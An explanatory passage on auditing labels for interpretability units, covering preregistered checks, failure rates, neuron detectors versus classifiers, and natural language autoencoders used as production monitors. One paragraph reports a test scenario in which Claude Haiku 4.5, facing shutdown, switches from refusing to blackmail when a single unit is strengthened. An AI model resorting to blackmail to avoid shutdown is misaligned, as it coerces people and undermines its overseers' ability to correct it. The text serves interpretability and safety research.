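- the selection of the unit: at random from 16,384 latents, before anyone read its examples
- the labels tried: two, including the one that failed
- the data: three sets of web text and one of forum posts, with one passage per document
- the rules set in advance: any activation above zero counts, and both intervals must lie above 0.70
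- the scores, with corrected intervals and the scores of the random directions
- the failures: the latent missed 18% of the web passages that fit the label, and the label fitted only 71% of the weakest activations
- the checks left out: another training seed, a network with random weights, and languages other than English

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating what kind of claim the evidence supports and which alternatives remain open. If two labels fit equally well, the report should give both. Here, it should mention the untested label about heating things in general.

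An audit should also state what each score was measured against. Tigges and colleagues report that their descriptions predict whether a neuron will fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, and they specify that this is "vs random text", an easier comparison than closely related passages.

### Which checks each use needs

Someone browsing for ideas needs very few of these checks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its framework because the purpose of that work is to generate hypotheses. Reading a few weakly activating examples alongside the strongest is still worthwhile, since it takes a minute and may expose a bad label before anyone builds on it. A label found while browsing should be properly tested before anyone reports it as a finding.

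When debugging one behaviour, intervening on a unit while the model processes the affected inputs is more informative than scoring its label on all text. Anthropic's team looked for units that could make Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario where it faced shutdown. Several units had top examples about desperation, but only one of them made the model switch from refusing to blackmailing when strengthened. For this purpose, choosing the wrong unit, even one with an accurate label, does more harm than a label that is wrong about unrelated text.

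Anyone using a neuron as a detector should compare it with other detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons using their top-activating passages, automated descriptions and effects on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An auditor who has labelled thousands of passages to check a neuron could train a classifier on some of them, and keep the neuron only if it outperforms the classifier on the rest.

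A safety claim needs all of the checks, run on data from the setting it covers. Results on web text are weak evidence about a model acting as an agent with access to email and code. Someone other than the label's author should choose the test inputs. Claims that something is absent are especially hard to support. The invented latent was inactive on 18% of the web passages that fit its final label, which is tolerable for a label about cooking. If the label were "plans to deceive the user", with the same scores, an inactive latent would not be enough to conclude that the model had no such plan.

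Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that tools for translating a model's internal activity into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These tools do not produce labels from top-activating examples. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one of them, which trains one copy of a language model to describe a layer's activations at a single token and another copy to rebuild the activations from that description. Each description applies to one token in one text, whereas a unit's label has to hold across many texts, so success with one is not evidence for the other.

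The descriptions can also include false details, such as naming a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use them mainly to generate hypotheses, which they then check by other means. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the team to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages. Good reconstruction would not have confirmed the hypothesis by itself. The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on a small Qwen model in which one autoencoder started from implausible descriptions and another from plausible ones. The first rebuilt the activations almost as accurately as the second, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible.
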